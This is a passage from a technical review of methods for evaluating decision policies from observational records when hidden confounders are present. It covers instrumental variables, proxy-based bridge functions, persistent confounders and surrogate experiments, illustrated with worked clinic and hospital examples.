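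The study cannot settle this. For privacy reasons, Xu and colleagues did not report results on the original data. They fitted a simulator to the data, with a logistic regression for downloads and a linear model for the next state, and tested the estimators on simulated records. To find the "true" policy value, they generated 100 million histories from the simulator and weighted them with products of c(Z | S) / P(Z | S), the weights from their own theorem. The instrumental estimator was nearly unbiased relative to this reference value, and the standard estimators fell well below it. These results support the estimation procedure, but they cannot reveal an error in the identifying assumptions, because the reference value was computed with the theorem's weights. They also do not show what the company would have earned under the new policy.

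### Assumptions about decisions instead of outcomes

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2022) allows the effect of the action to vary freely with the hidden variable. It assumes instead that the instrument's effect on the action within each state s, δ(s), is the same at every value of the hidden variable.

Let f be any function of the reward and next state, and let 1(A = 1) equal 1 for treated patients and 0 for others. Under this assumption,

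E[f 1(A = 1) | s, Z = 1] − E[f 1(A = 1) | s, Z = 0]

= Σ_u P(u | s) δ(s) E[f | s, do(1), u]

= δ(s) E[f | s, do(1)]

Dividing by δ(s) gives the average of f under treatment, whatever f is, so a non-linear value function causes no difficulty. Each record receives the weight ± π(A | S) / [δ(S) P(Z | S)]. The sign is positive if the action follows the instrument, meaning treatment with a reminder or no treatment without one, and negative otherwise. For the policy of treating everyone in the one-visit clinic, the two methods weight the records as follows:

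| Method | Reminder, treated | Reminder, untreated | No reminder, treated | No reminder, untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 3.5 | 3.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Fu and colleagues | 5 | 0 | −5 | 0 |

Both give 0.60. In the operation example with the original doctors, the second set of weights gives the correct values, 0.65 and 0.80, while the first gives 0.62 and 0.77. If reminders affect only the mild cases, the second set fails too, giving 0.80 for both policies. Its estimates are also noisier in the clinic, with a standard error of about 0.08 for 1,000 patients, compared with 0.06 if the analyst uses the weights alone. Xu and colleagues consider their doubly robust estimator more efficient than Fu and colleagues', but the comparison is fair only where both assumptions hold.

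With memoryless confounding, the weights W lead to a new Bellman equation:

V(s) = E[ W (R + γV(S')) | S = s ]

Fu and colleagues also prove that products of the weights identify the value even when confounding is not memoryless. This requires multiplying weights over the whole history, which makes it impractical for long processes. Their theory covers more than two actions, provided the instrument has one value for each action.

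Their main aim is to learn a policy from the log with a pessimistic algorithm, like PESCAL in the front-door setting. For each candidate policy, the algorithm keeps every value function that satisfies the Bellman equation almost as well as the best-fitting one. It also allows for errors in δ and in the instrument's probabilities. It scores each policy by the lowest value in its set and chooses the policy with the highest score. With N histories of T steps, the chosen policy's value falls short of the best candidate's by at most order log(NT)/√(NT), so doubling the length of the histories lowers this bound as much as doubling their number.

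This version needs the log to cover only the states the best policy would reach, but the functions available to the algorithm must include the value function of every candidate policy. Another version, based on state ratios, needs the value function of the best policy only, but the log must cover every state that any candidate would reach. A doubly robust version works under either set of conditions. None of the three requires the log to come from a process that has settled into its long-run behaviour.

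### Linear models and instruments made by an algorithm

A more detailed model of the process can replace both kinds of no-interaction assumption. *Instrumental Variable Value Iteration for Causal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presents one such method, which learns a policy for a fixed number of steps. The method assumes that the next state is a linear function of known features of the state and action, plus Gaussian noise. This noise is the hidden confounder, which may therefore affect the action and the next state but not the current reward. The analyst uses the instrument to estimate the linear function. If the size of the noise is also known, the model gives the whole distribution of the next state, so the value function may take any shape.

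Lu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Estimation of Confounded Linear MDPs*, study the opposite case, in which the confounder affects the reward but not the next state. The reward is φ(s, a)·w + ε, where φ is a known list of d features, w is unknown, and ε is noise related to the recorded actions. The instrument z must satisfy E[ε | z] = 0. Averaging the reward equation over records with the same z then gives

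E[r | z] = E[φ(s, a) | z]·w

The estimator has two stages. The first estimates the average features for each value of the instrument, and the second regresses rewards on these averages. In the one-visit clinic, the features are indicators for no treatment and treatment, and their averages are (0.3, 0.7) with a reminder and (0.7, 0.3) without. Solving 0.3w₀ + 0.7w₁ = 0.54 and 0.7w₀ + 0.3w₁ = 0.46 gives recovery rates of 0.40 without treatment and 0.60 with it. For a process with many steps, a similar regression predicts the features of the next state under the target policy, and solving a linear equation then gives the value function.

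Lu and colleagues prove that, up to logarithmic factors and smaller terms, the error with n records is at most of order

√( d / (σ² (1 − γ)⁴ n) )

where σ measures how much the average features vary with the instrument. For the original reminder σ is 0.08, and for the one that changes the treatment rate by only 0.04 it is 0.0008, which makes the bound a hundred times larger. The estimator is also asymptotically normal. Lu and colleagues additionally list as an assumption that the instrument is independent of ε given the state and action. The clinic's reminder violates this, since treated patients without a reminder are more severely ill, but the equation above needs only the zero average.

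An organisation that uses an algorithm to make decisions may already have an instrument in its log. Lu and colleagues sketch an example based on *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Luo and Zhang, 2021), in which each action is a sum a₁ + a₂. The a₂ part is random, averages zero and is related to the noise in the reward, while a₁ is unrelated to that noise. The state and a₁ together form the instrument. For instance, an algorithm might recommend a price (a₁), and staff might adjust it (a₂) after hearing about a local event that also affects sales. The analyst would study how revenue varies with the recommended price instead of the final one. This works if the adjustments average zero for every state and recommendation, but it fails if staff systematically lower high recommendations. An organisation can also create an instrument by adding random variation to its recommendations.

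### A few decisions with full histories

Medical and economic studies often involve only two or three decisions, so the analyst can condition on the whole recorded history H_t. Chen and colleagues extend their formula for instruments with many values to this setting. They require each new instrument value to be independent of all hidden variables so far, given the history. The treatment probability must be a sum of one term that depends on the hidden variables and another that depends on the instrument. The average outcome of a fixed sequence of treatments is then

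E[Y(a_1, …, a_T)] = E[ Y Π_t (Z_t − E[Z_t | H_t]) 1(A_t = a_t) / Cov(1(A_t = a_t), Z_t | H_t) ]

Hidden variables may persist throughout and affect every treatment and the outcome. Suppose the clinic tosses a new coin at each of two visits to decide whether to issue a reminder (Z_t = 1), and half of the patients have a lasting frailty (U = 1). Doctors treat with probability 0.1 + 0.4Z_t + 0.4U, and patients recover with probability 0.5 + 0.1A1 + 0.2A2 − 0.4U, where A1 and A2 indicate treatment at each visit. The share of patients who receive both treatments and recover is 26.2% among those with two reminders, 11.0% among those with one, and 5.4% among those with none. The formula gives (0.262 − 0.110 − 0.110 + 0.054) / (0.4 × 0.4) = 0.60, which is the true value of always treating.

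The weighted average has a large variance. Each patient who receives both treatments has a weight of 25 or −25, and with 1,000 patients the standard error is 0.29. Chen and colleagues reduce the error with a doubly robust estimator that works backwards from the last decision. In their two-step simulations, the bias was small and coverage was generally close to 95%. For always treating, the average estimated standard error was 0.60 with 2,000 patients and 0.21 with 5,000. The increase in sample size alone would have reduced it only to about 0.38, so some of the smaller samples probably had estimated denominators close to zero. When Chen and colleagues left the first decision as it was and set only the second, the standard errors were 0.14 and 0.07.

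They found a similar contrast in data on 9,223 people from an American job-training programme. The first decision was whether to finish high school, with the number of high schools per square mile as the instrument. The second was whether to join the programme, with assignment by lottery as the instrument. The outcome was whether later earnings exceeded the median. Estimates for policies that set only the programme decision had standard errors between 0.012 and 0.017, compared with 0.09 to 0.16 for policies that also set the schooling decision. The programme appeared most useful when only people below the 80th percentile of earlier earnings received training. The results on schooling are weaker evidence, because school density barely changes who graduates and may also reflect how wealthy or urban an area is.

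An analyst can reduce the variance by assuming a simple pattern across treatment sequences. A marginal structural model describes the average outcome of every sequence with a short formula, such as a constant plus a fixed amount for each treatment. *Instrumental Variable Estimation of Marginal Structural Mean Models for Time-Varying Treatment* (Michael, Cui and colleagues, 2024) combines such a model with a no-interaction assumption and a new instrument value at each time. According to Chen and Zhang, the paper applies this method to mothers in Pennsylvania who had exactly two babies between 1996 and 2005, to study how delivering at hospitals with high-level neonatal intensive care affects survival. The instrument was how much further a mother would have to travel to such a hospital than to one with a lower level of care. *Instrumental Variable Estimation of the Marginal Structural Cox Model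 for Time-Varying Treatments* (2023) adapts the approach to survival times.

Chen and Zhang avoid no-interaction assumptions and work with bounds. At the last stage, they use the instrument to bound the expected reward of each action after each history. They then take a weighted average of the lower and upper bounds, with weights that reflect how cautious the decision-maker is, and choose the action with the highest average. They add this average to the reward from the previous stage, bound the expected total, and repeat the process back to the first stage. If all the weight is on the lower bounds, the result is a lower bound on the policy's value. Other weights give a criterion for ranking policies, which need not bound their true values.

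They also propose a safer rule for changing an existing policy, which replaces an action only if the bounds show that another is better. In the one-visit clinic, comparing the lower limits, the upper limits or the midpoints would favor treating everyone over treating no one. But the bounds on the effect of treatment include zero, so the safer rule keeps the clinic's current policy. If the bounds are valid, the new policy cannot be worse than the old one. It can also improve on the policy that would be best if there were no hidden confounding, because an instrument sometimes shows that the ordinary estimate has the wrong sign.

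Chen and Zhang's application again concerns premature babies, with travel time as the instrument. They want to find out who should deliver at a high-level hospital, since these hospitals have limited capacity. Earlier studies suggested large benefits for very premature babies and little for those born at 37 weeks. Most mothers' travel times stay the same between deliveries, so Chen and Zhang use mothers who moved home and therefore have a second value of the instrument. However, if parents of a sick first baby move closer to a specialist hospital for reasons that the records omit, the second travel time is no longer independent of the hidden causes, and even the bounds can be wrong.

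## Hidden causes that persist from step to step

Most of the formulas for long processes assume that confounding is memoryless, but many hidden causes, such as a genetic condition, persist from step to step. The past and future are then no longer independent given the recorded state, because earlier records still carry information about the hidden cause.

### A frailty that lasts for both visits

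Suppose the clinic sees each patient twice, and half of the patients have a lasting, unrecorded frailty (U = 1). The state recorded at the second visit, S2, is whether the patient has a fever. The probability of fever is 0.3 + 0.4U − 0.2A1, and the probability of recovery is 0.6 + 0.2A2 − 0.4U, so fever is a sign of frailty but does not itself affect recovery. The true value is 0.60 for always treating and 0.40 for never treating.

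A stepwise method, such as the Bellman equation with fever as the state, computes

Σ_s2 P(s2 | a1) E[Y | s2, a2]

The g-formula for the whole history uses E[Y | a1, s2, a2] instead. With unlimited records, the results depend on how the doctors made their decisions:

| Doctors | Policy | True value | Stepwise | Whole history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin at each visit | Always treat | 0.60 | 0.617 | 0.60 |
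| Toss a coin at each visit | Never treat | 0.40 | 0.383 | 0.40 |
| Treat 80% of frail patients, 20% of others | Always treat | 0.60 | 0.485 | 0.426 |
| Treat 80% of frail patients, 20% of others | Never treat | 0.40 | 0.515 | 0.574 |

The stepwise answer is wrong even when doctors assign treatment by coin toss, so that nothing confounds their decisions. Treatment prevents some fevers, so a fever despite treatment is stronger evidence of frailty than a fever without it. If the clinic treated everyone, 83% of patients with a fever would be frail, but the figure is 75% in the records, which mix treated and untreated patients. Also conditioning on the first treatment corrects this error.

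When the doctors respond to frailty, each extra treatment in the history makes the comparison group less representative of the clinic's population. Of the patients treated at the second visit, 80% are frail, and of those treated at both visits, 94% are.

Both clinics are partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which a hidden state evolves over time and the records contain only observations that depend on it. Zhang and Jiang (2025), in *Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs*, call such a process unconfounded if the recorded decisions depended only on observations. The coin-tossing clinic is unconfounded, so the whole history is enough there. In the other clinic, the decisions depended on the hidden state, and Andersen and Zhao explain that policy values in POMDPs are not identified in general.

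Over many steps, the stepwise error can grow to almost the policy's entire value. Kausik and colleagues construct a process in which a hidden advantage lasts only while the decision-maker keeps choosing action 1. A policy that always chooses action 1 earns a reward of 1 per step. The behaviour policy chooses by coin toss, so nearly every recorded episode soon loses the advantage, and stepwise regression learns from those episodes. For 1,000 steps the true value is 1,000, but the regression's estimate is below 30, even with infinite data. Weighting by whole histories would be correct in principle, but only one episode in 2^1000 follows the policy throughout.

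### What each kind of persistence allows

Kausik and colleagues classify hidden variables by their memory:

| Hidden variable | What the records can give | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn afresh at each step | Bounds, given a limit on how strongly past actions depended on it | Stepwise regression, or a search for the worst case that fits the records |
| Depends on the past in any way | No guarantee from those methods, whose error can grow in proportion to the number of steps | More structure needed |
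| Fixed for the whole episode | The exact value, if episodes are long enough | Clustering |

The most persistent kind of confounder, a fixed cause, is the one that allows an exact answer, because it influences every step of an episode and a long episode can reveal it. In the clinic, a rule that calls patients frail if they received treatment at more than half of their visits, with a coin toss for ties, would misclassify one in five patients after two visits but fewer than two in 1,000 after 20.

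The method of Kausik and colleagues sorts episodes into groups with similar transitions, estimates the policy value in each group, and averages these values, weighted by group size. The number of groups must be known, and any two values of the hidden variable must produce clearly different transition probabilities in some state and action that episodes with either value reach often. The number of episodes required then grows roughly with the square of their length, provided each lasts longer than a multiple of the mixing time, which is the time it takes for the starting state to have little effect on the current state.

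Some requirement of this kind is unavoidable. Kausik and colleagues construct two processes whose episodes have identical distributions up to about the mixing time, but whose policy values differ in proportion to the number of steps, so adding more patients with short histories would not help distinguish the processes.

They tested the method on a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, after hiding whether each patient had diabetes. They also hid glucose levels during the clustering, since these would have revealed who had diabetes. With episodes of 60 steps, the method did much better than one that ignored the hidden variable, but its accuracy depended on the clustering algorithm. The reference values were also estimates, computed with diabetes status known.

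### Two noisy measurements of the hidden state

When episodes are short, an analyst may still be able to use proxies, which are recorded variables that imperfectly reflect the hidden cause. The method needs two kinds of proxy. *Fortified Proximal Causal Inference with Many Invalid Proxies* (2025) defines a treatment-side proxy Z as one related to the outcome only through the hidden confounder, and an outcome-side proxy W as one related to the treatment only through that confounder.

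Suppose each patient in the clinic took a walking test before the first visit (Z), and a nurse noted on arrival whether the patient looked weak (W). Frail patients do poorly on the test with probability 0.7 and others with probability 0.3. The nurse notes weakness in 80% of frail patients and 20% of others. The doctors see neither result but recognise frailty themselves, and treat 80% of frail patients and 20% of others at each visit. Of 1,000 patients, 340 receive treatment twice:

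| Walking test | Treated twice | Nurse notes weakness | Recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 230 | 78.4% | 41.0% |
| Good | 110 | 72.4% | 45.1% |

Adjusting for the test and the note as though they were the confounder gives 0.457 for always treating, far below the true 0.60, because they measure frailty too crudely. But the two rows differ only in their share of frail patients, and the percentages for weakness and recovery both change linearly with that share. Between the rows, weakness falls by 6.1 points and recovery rises by 4.0. The nurse notes weakness in 50% of all patients. Extending the line from 72.4% weakness to 50% raises recovery by another 14.9 points, to 60%.

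With more categories, matrices replace the line. Let P(W | a, Z) be the matrix with a row for each value of W and a column for each value of Z. The independence conditions give

P(y | a, Z) = P(y | a, U) P(U | a, Z)

P(W | a, Z) = P(W | U) P(U | a, Z)

P(W) = P(W | U) P(U)

If the matrices are invertible, everything that involves the doctors' choices cancels:

P(y | a, Z) P(W | a, Z)⁻¹ P(W) = P(y | a, U) P(U) = P(y | do(a))

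Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit (2020), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments*, take this argument from earlier work on single decisions and extend it to sequences. Their insight is that a POMDP supplies its own proxies. Given the current hidden state, the previous observation O_{k−1} and the current one O_k are independent, so they can play the parts of Z and W. The distribution of the reward at step t under a policy π is then

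P_π(r_t) = Σ Π_{k≤t} π(a_k | h_k) × P(r_t, o_t | a_t, O_{t−1}) G_t G_{t−1} … G_1

G_k = P(O_k | a_k, O_{k−1})⁻¹ P(O_k, o_{k−1} | a_{k−1}, O_{k−2})

where the sum runs over recorded histories. The matrix G_1 is P(O_1 | a_1, O_0)⁻¹ P(O_1), which requires an observation O_0 from before the first decision. Each G_k ends with the distribution of the hidden state among patients who received a_{k−1}, and G_{k−1} begins with the inverse of the same matrix, so the doctors' habits cancel at every step.

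The rank condition requires the matrix P(O_k | a_k, O_{k−1}) to be invertible for every action, and at least as many possible observations as hidden states. The previous observation is related to the current one only through the hidden state, so the matrix's rank cannot exceed the number of hidden states, and in effect the two numbers must be equal. For yes-or-no variables, the condition holds if the previous observation helps to predict the current one after each action. It fails if the hidden state is drawn independently at each step, because the past then contains no information about it. The method therefore requires the hidden state to persist between steps, which is also what makes stepwise formulas fail.

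Inverting large matrices takes a lot of data, so Tennenholtz and colleagues also treat a decoupled version, in which the records contain part of the state and a separate noisy observation of the rest. The matrices then need only as many rows as the unrecorded part has values. They tested this version on simulated patients whose doctors reacted to their own mood and to how well the patient looked, with the doctors' notes serving as proxies. In a typical simulation, the estimate stayed accurate however strong the confounding was, whereas importance weighting wrongly ranked the new policy above the doctors' policy once confounding passed a moderate level. They also searched for unfavourable cases, and in one the matrices were nearly impossible to invert and the estimates became erratic. Each simulation used ten million histories of four steps, although every variable had only two yes-or-no features.

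### Bridge functions

Matrices don't work for continuous measurements such as blood pressure. Bennett and Kallus (2021), in *Proximal Reinforcement Learning*, replace them with two bridge functions. For a single decision with outcome Y, these solve

E[h(W, a) | Z, A = a] = E[1(π chooses a) Y | Z, A = a]

E[q(Z, a) | W, A = a] = 1 / P(A = a | W)

The policy value is the average of Σ_a h(W, a) over all patients. The outcome bridge h replaces the Q-function, and the action bridge q replaces the importance weight.

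In the clinic, with treatment at both visits counted as one action, h is 0.267 for patients who looked weak and 0.933 for the rest, with an average of 0.60. The two values are further apart than the true recovery rates, 0.40 for frail patients and 0.80 for the others, because h corrects for the nurse's mistakes. The action bridge is −16.0 after a poor walking test and 42.6 after a good one. If the records included frailty, the weights would be 1.6 and 25.

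Bennett and Kallus combine the two bridges in a doubly robust expression:

Σ_a h(W, a) + q(Z, A) [1(π chooses A) Y − h(W, A)]

For one decision, the average of this expression is correct if either bridge is correct. For a sequence of decisions, the analyst works backwards, discounting the expression, adding it to the previous reward, and using the sum as the outcome of the previous decision. Multiplying by the earlier action bridges converts averages in the records into averages under the target policy. If all the estimated bridges converge fast enough, the final estimate is asymptotically normal, and it is also efficient under further conditions that make the bridges unique.

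The choice of proxies limits which policies the analyst can evaluate. If Z is the previous observation and W the current one, the policy may use only the current observation. A policy that uses the last k steps needs a Z from before those steps, which is usually a weaker proxy. The most flexible option is to take two independent measurements at each step and withhold one from the policy. A hospital could do this with an expensive test that it runs only while collecting the data.

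The theory also needs the proxies to capture everything relevant about the hidden state. Completeness states this formally. For a hidden state S and an observation O, it requires that

E[g(S) | O, A = a] = 0 for every value of O only if g(S) = 0

Completeness requires that no nonzero function of the hidden state average to zero at every observation. For discrete variables, this is a rank condition. Bennett and Kallus need completeness for their generalisation of the matrix formula, but for the bridge method they assume only that there are functions h and q that solve the corresponding equations conditioned on U instead of the proxy. Several solutions may exist, and all give the same policy value.

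In *Cross-fitted Proximal Learning for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2026) use bridges to recover the distributions of rewards and next observations for policies that may depend on the whole history. They assume that the bridges exist, that completeness holds, and that an extra measurement is available from before the first action. *On Multiple Robustness of Proximal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2025) uses a similar pair of proxies at each stage of a medical treatment.

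### A test on simulated sepsis patients

Bennett and Kallus first tested their estimator on three-step episodes of a process with three hidden states, which were observed with 20% error. Its estimates converged to the true values, while those from a model that treated observations as states were usually biased. A direct estimate based on the generalised matrix formula performed very poorly.

The next experiment used the sepsis simulator, with diabetes status missing for a quarter of the patients. The new policy had a true value of −2.28, worse than the simulated doctors' −1.80. The table shows the results of 50 repetitions with 10,000 histories of three steps each.

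| Method | Mean estimate (standard deviation) | Correctly ranked the new policy as worse |
|---|---|---|
| Bridges, best single tuning | −2.37 (0.60) | 82% |
| Bridges, automatic tuning | −2.46 (0.18) | 100% |
| Observations treated as states | −1.26 (0.05) | 0% |

Choosing the best single tuning required knowing the true value, which a hospital would not know. The automatic method computed estimates under 81 settings, discarded those outside the range of observed rewards and took the median. It worked well here, but no theorem supports it, and its bias of −0.18 is too large to be due to chance over 50 repetitions. The simulator has 2,880 states and only 1,440 possible observations, so it does not meet the simple rank condition, and exact bridges may not exist.

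### How much data long histories need

Bennett and Kallus expect the variance of their estimator to grow roughly with the square of the number of steps if the bridges stay the same size. Their bound does not support this, because it contains a product of action bridges with one factor per step. Even without hidden variables, the action bridge is 2 for a doctor who chooses between two treatments by tossing a coin, so the product doubles at every step and grows exponentially, as ordinary importance weights do.

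Zhang and Jiang show when an analyst can avoid such growth in unconfounded POMDPs. They distinguish model-free methods, which use the target policy's choices only on histories in the log, from model-based methods, which fit a model of the hidden process and simulate the policy in it. When the target policy depends on the whole history, they prove that every model-free method needs a number of records that grows faster than polynomially with the number of steps. There are exponentially many histories, and the log doesn't show what the policy would do after most of them. A model-based method can succeed with polynomially many records if the log covers the hidden states well and either the behaviour policy used only the current observation or that observation is informative about the hidden state. Zhang and Jiang conjecture that the problem is intractable when neither holds.

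In *A Covering Framework for Offline POMDPs Learning using Belief Space Metric*, Zhu and Lu (2026) obtain better guarantees by restricting the policies. If both policies barely depend on anything older than T steps, the log has to cover only the recent part of each history. With two observations and two actions, there are about 1.1 trillion histories of 20 steps but only 64 of three steps. In one of their examples, the error bound shrinks like n^(−1/4), where n is the number of records, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many records.

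Neither result applies when doctors respond to something the records omit. Both papers assume the analyst knows the behaviour policy's probabilities, which in a confounded clinic would require knowing the hidden state.

### Untestable completeness and unstable equations

An analyst can check whether the observed matrix is invertible, but not whether the hidden state has more values than the proxies can distinguish. Suppose half of the clinic's frail patients are moderately frail and half severely frail, and neither the walking test nor the nurse's note distinguishes them. The doctors can tell them apart, and at each visit they treat 60% of moderate cases and all severe ones. With treatment, moderate cases recover with probability 0.7 and severe ones with probability 0.1. The true value of always treating is still 0.60, but the proxy formula gives 0.53. The calculation doesn't reveal this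 error, because the matrix is invertible and the observed bridge equation has a solution.

Bennett and Kallus assume that bridges exist, which is weaker than assuming completeness but still not testable. In this example, no outcome bridge exists for the true hidden state, since the same note would have to predict recovery rates of both 0.7 and 0.1. Bennett and Kallus's better argument is that we can judge the assumption from knowledge of the process, by asking whether any aspect of the hidden state affects decisions and outcomes without affecting the measurements. That question may be answerable for a sensor with known errors, but it is much harder to answer for everything a doctor notices about a patient.

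The other objection is that small errors in the data can cause large errors in the solution. With 1,000 patients in the original two-visit clinic, the usual large-sample formula gives a standard error of 0.28 for the estimated value of always treating. This understates the uncertainty, because the calculation divides by the 6-point difference in the nurse's notes, which has a standard error of about 5 points. A walking test that 90% of frail patients and 10% of others failed would reduce the standard error to 0.11. Small violations of the conditions can also cause large errors. If a poor test result also led to extra care that raised recovery by 0.02, the true value would be 0.61 and the estimate 0.53.

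Most estimators reduce the instability by penalising extreme solutions, which lowers variance but adds some bias. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos use cross-fitting, but leave for later a correction that would make the bridges less sensitive to first-stage errors. For single decisions, Jung's *Proximal Balancing for Causal Effect Estimation under Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) avoids the equations altogether. The method learns a summary of the proxies and other recorded variables that makes the treatment groups comparable, then adjusts for it. The proxies must be rich enough to provide such a summary. The clinic's two yes-or-no measurements are not, since adjusting for both gave 0.457.

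*Fortified Proximal Causal Inference with Many Invalid Proxies* addresses violations of the independence conditions. It argues that valid treatment-side proxies are often harder to find than valid outcome-side ones, and develops estimators of an average treatment effect that allow some treatment-side proxies to be invalid if the outcome-side proxies are valid. In the clinic, this would matter if the walking test led to extra care.

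## Learning from interventions on the environment and from several environments

Most of the methods so far rely on records of decisions that the analyst could observe but not influence. Often an organisation can also intervene by letting a computer make the decisions for a while, randomising something that influences them, or running a small trial. It may also have records from several hospitals or regions, and the differences between these can be informative.

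### Records from a deployed policy

Suppose a computer assigns treatment at the clinic using data on whether each patient has a fever, but not on how severe the illness is. It uses a random number generator to treat 80% of patients with a fever and 20% of the others. Half of the patients are severely ill (U = 1), 60% of severe and 20% of mild cases have a fever, and the probability of recovery is 0.6 + 0.2A − 0.4U, where A = 1 for treated patients and 0 for the others. Overall, 54.5% of treated and 44.3% of untreated patients recover, a difference of about half the true effect. Among patients with a fever, 50% of the treated and 30% of the untreated recover. Among those without a fever, the rates are 66.7% and 46.7%. Averaging these rates over the 40% of patients who have a fever and the 60% who don't gives the correct recovery probabilities, 0.60 if everybody is treated and 0.40 if nobody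 is.

Severity causes no bias here because it influences treatment only through fever, which the clinic records. Bareinboim and colleagues give two general conditions for avoiding such bias in a sequence of decisions. The recorded history must contain every variable in the model that influences an action, and any other influence on the action must be independent of the background variables that affect the rest of the system. A computer that follows a known policy meets both conditions by construction.

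Sequential ignorability follows. The action is A_t = g(H_t, ε_t), where H_t is the recorded history and ε_t is the computer's random draw. The potential future states and rewards describe what would happen if someone set all the actions from outside, so they depend on the background variables but not on any draw. The history depends on the background variables and on earlier draws. Since ε_t is independent of the background variables and the earlier draws, the action is independent of the potential future states and rewards given H_t.

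An analyst can therefore use records from one deployed policy to evaluate any other policy with the same inputs, even if there are hidden causes. The analyst can calculate the importance weights without modelling behaviour, because the computer's probabilities are known. Positivity must still hold, and the records must include the inputs. Without the fever column, the analyst would get the misleading difference of 0.10. If doctors sometimes override the computer, the treatments patients receive are confounded again, but a randomised recommendation can still serve as an instrument.

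Bareinboim and colleagues point out that passive records and experimental data from a confounded Markov decision process can both have the Markov property, so testing for that property can't tell them apart. They also prove that experimental data do not determine what the passive records would look like. This second result matters when a new policy is to be compared with the doctors' own judgement. Suppose treatment raises the probability of recovery by 0.30 in severe cases and lowers it by 0.10 in mild ones. A trial that assigned treatment by coin toss would give recovery rates of 0.50 for treating everybody and 0.40 for treating nobody. Doctors who recognise severity and treat 80% of severe and 20% of mild cases achieve 0.51. To measure that rate, the trial would need a group of patients whom doctors treat as usual.

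### Experiments on something other than the treatment

It may be unethical to assign a treatment at random but easy to randomise something that influences it. Suppose the receptionist gives patients a morning appointment (L = 1) with probability 0.1 + 0.4U + 0.4V. Callers who sound very ill get priority, and V = 1 means that a senior doctor who prefers mornings is on duty, which is half of the time. The treatment takes hours to set up, and the senior doctor uses it more than the others, so patients receive it with probability 0.1 + 0.4L + 0.4V. Nobody records U or V.

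In the log, the recovery rate is 0.57 for treated and 0.43 for untreated patients. The difference of 0.14 is lower than the true effect of 0.20 because the path A ← L ← U → Y is open. Adjusting for the appointment L blocks that path but opens A ← V → L ← U → Y, on which L is a collider, and the estimate becomes 0.24. No formula that uses only the log can recover the true effect for every model with this diagram.

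Now the clinic assigns appointments by coin toss for a month. Treatment still depends on the appointment and the doctor, but neither is now related to severity. As a result, 60% of treated and 40% of untreated patients recover. Two rules of the do-calculus justify reading the effect from these figures:

P(y | do(a))

= P(y | do(a), do(l)) (once treatment is set, the appointment has no effect on recovery)

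= P(y | a, do(l)) (once the appointment is set, no back-door path connects treatment and recovery)

Elias Bareinboim and Judea Pearl studied such surrogate experiments in 2012, using the example of cholesterol's effect on heart disease. Researchers cannot set a person's cholesterol but can assign a diet. In the clinic, the assumptions can be partly checked because the formula must give the same answer for morning and afternoon appointments. If treated patients recovered more often in the morning during the experiment, one of the assumptions would be false. Unlike a randomised encouragement, the method needs no assumption about how treatment effects vary, because doctors in this clinic do not respond to severity directly.

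The same experiment can give the value of a rule that depends on the patient. Parbhoo, Joshi and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Generalizing Off-Policy Evaluation From a Causal Perspective For Sequential Decision-Making*, call a change of policy a soft intervention. In 2020, Juan Correa and Bareinboim published a calculus for these interventions, also known as stochastic interventions. Its rules resemble those for do(a), but they also use the diagram under the new policy, where arrows run from the policy's inputs to the action.

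For a policy π that responds to fever F, write P(y; π) for the distribution of recovery under π. Then

P(y; π)

= Σ_f,a P(f; π) π(a | f) P(y | f, a; π) (total probability)

= Σ_f,a P(f) π(a | f) P(y | f, a; π) (treatment comes after the fever and cannot affect it)

= Σ_f,a P(f) π(a | f) P(y | f, a, do(l)) (given fever, treatment is unrelated to severity both under π and in the experiment)

If fever is as common as before, treating only patients with a fever has a value of 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.467 = 0.48. We can take the share of patients with a fever from the large log and the recovery rates from the month of coin tosses.

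Checking the diagram under the policy matters because a formula for fixed actions may not hold for rules that respond to new information, as in the bactrim example.

An experiment can also randomise only some of the treatments in a sequence. If the first treatment depends only on recorded severity but hidden causes influence the second, randomising the second is enough to ensure sequential ignorability at both visits.

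### Correcting large records with a small trial

In the original one-visit clinic, a trial would show that the recorded recovery rate is 0.12 too low for treatment (0.48 instead of 0.60) and 0.12 too high for no treatment (0.52 instead of 0.40). An analyst might then correct the rates recorded for patients outside the trial by the same amounts.

Suppose the trial enrols 200 patients under 65, half of whom receive treatment. Older patients recover less often, and their recorded recovery rates are 0.38 with treatment and 0.42 without it. Subtracting the errors gives 0.50 and 0.30. These corrected rates are right only if the errors are the same for older patients as for those under 65. The errors can differ if doctors choose treatment differently for older patients, or if severity is more common among older patients or affects them differently.

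For example, suppose doctors decide on treatment for patients over 65 by coin toss. The records for this group would then be correct, at 0.50 and 0.30, but the correction would change them to 0.62 and 0.18, more than doubling the estimated effect. The trial can show whether the error varies among its participants, but not whether it is the same for people outside the trial.

If the assumption holds, the gain in precision can be large. With the trial's patients divided by diagnosis into 20 groups of ten, the trial alone estimates the effect in each group with a standard error of about 0.31. If there are many records and their error is the same in every group, the trial has to estimate only one correction, and the standard error falls to about 0.07. In 2018, Nathan Kallus, Aahlad Puli and Uri Shalit proposed a more flexible method that lets the error vary with recorded characteristics according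 to a simple formula, such as a straight line, and fits that formula to the trial data.

When confounding is memoryless, a trial of a long process can randomise one visit per patient instead of following each patient from beginning to end. This is enough to estimate P(s' | s, do(a)) if the trial includes patients in every relevant state. The analyst can then put these probabilities into the Bellman equation. Deconfounded optimistic value iteration also combines a log with new episodes, but the log must contain the confounder or a mediator.

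### Policies that work in every hospital

A policy can fail in a new place even if the analysis of the old records was correct. Suppose again that treatment raises recovery by 0.30 in severe cases and lowers it by 0.10 in mild ones. At hospital A, a blood marker is present in 80% of severe and 20% of mild cases. Hospital B uses a different laboratory test, which finds the marker in 20% of severe and 80% of mild cases. At hospital C, the marker is equally common but unrelated to severity. The rules have these values:

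| Rule | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat patients with the marker | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Treat everybody | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Treat nobody | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

An analyst with data from hospital A alone would choose the marker rule, gaining 0.01 there and losing 0.11 at hospital B.

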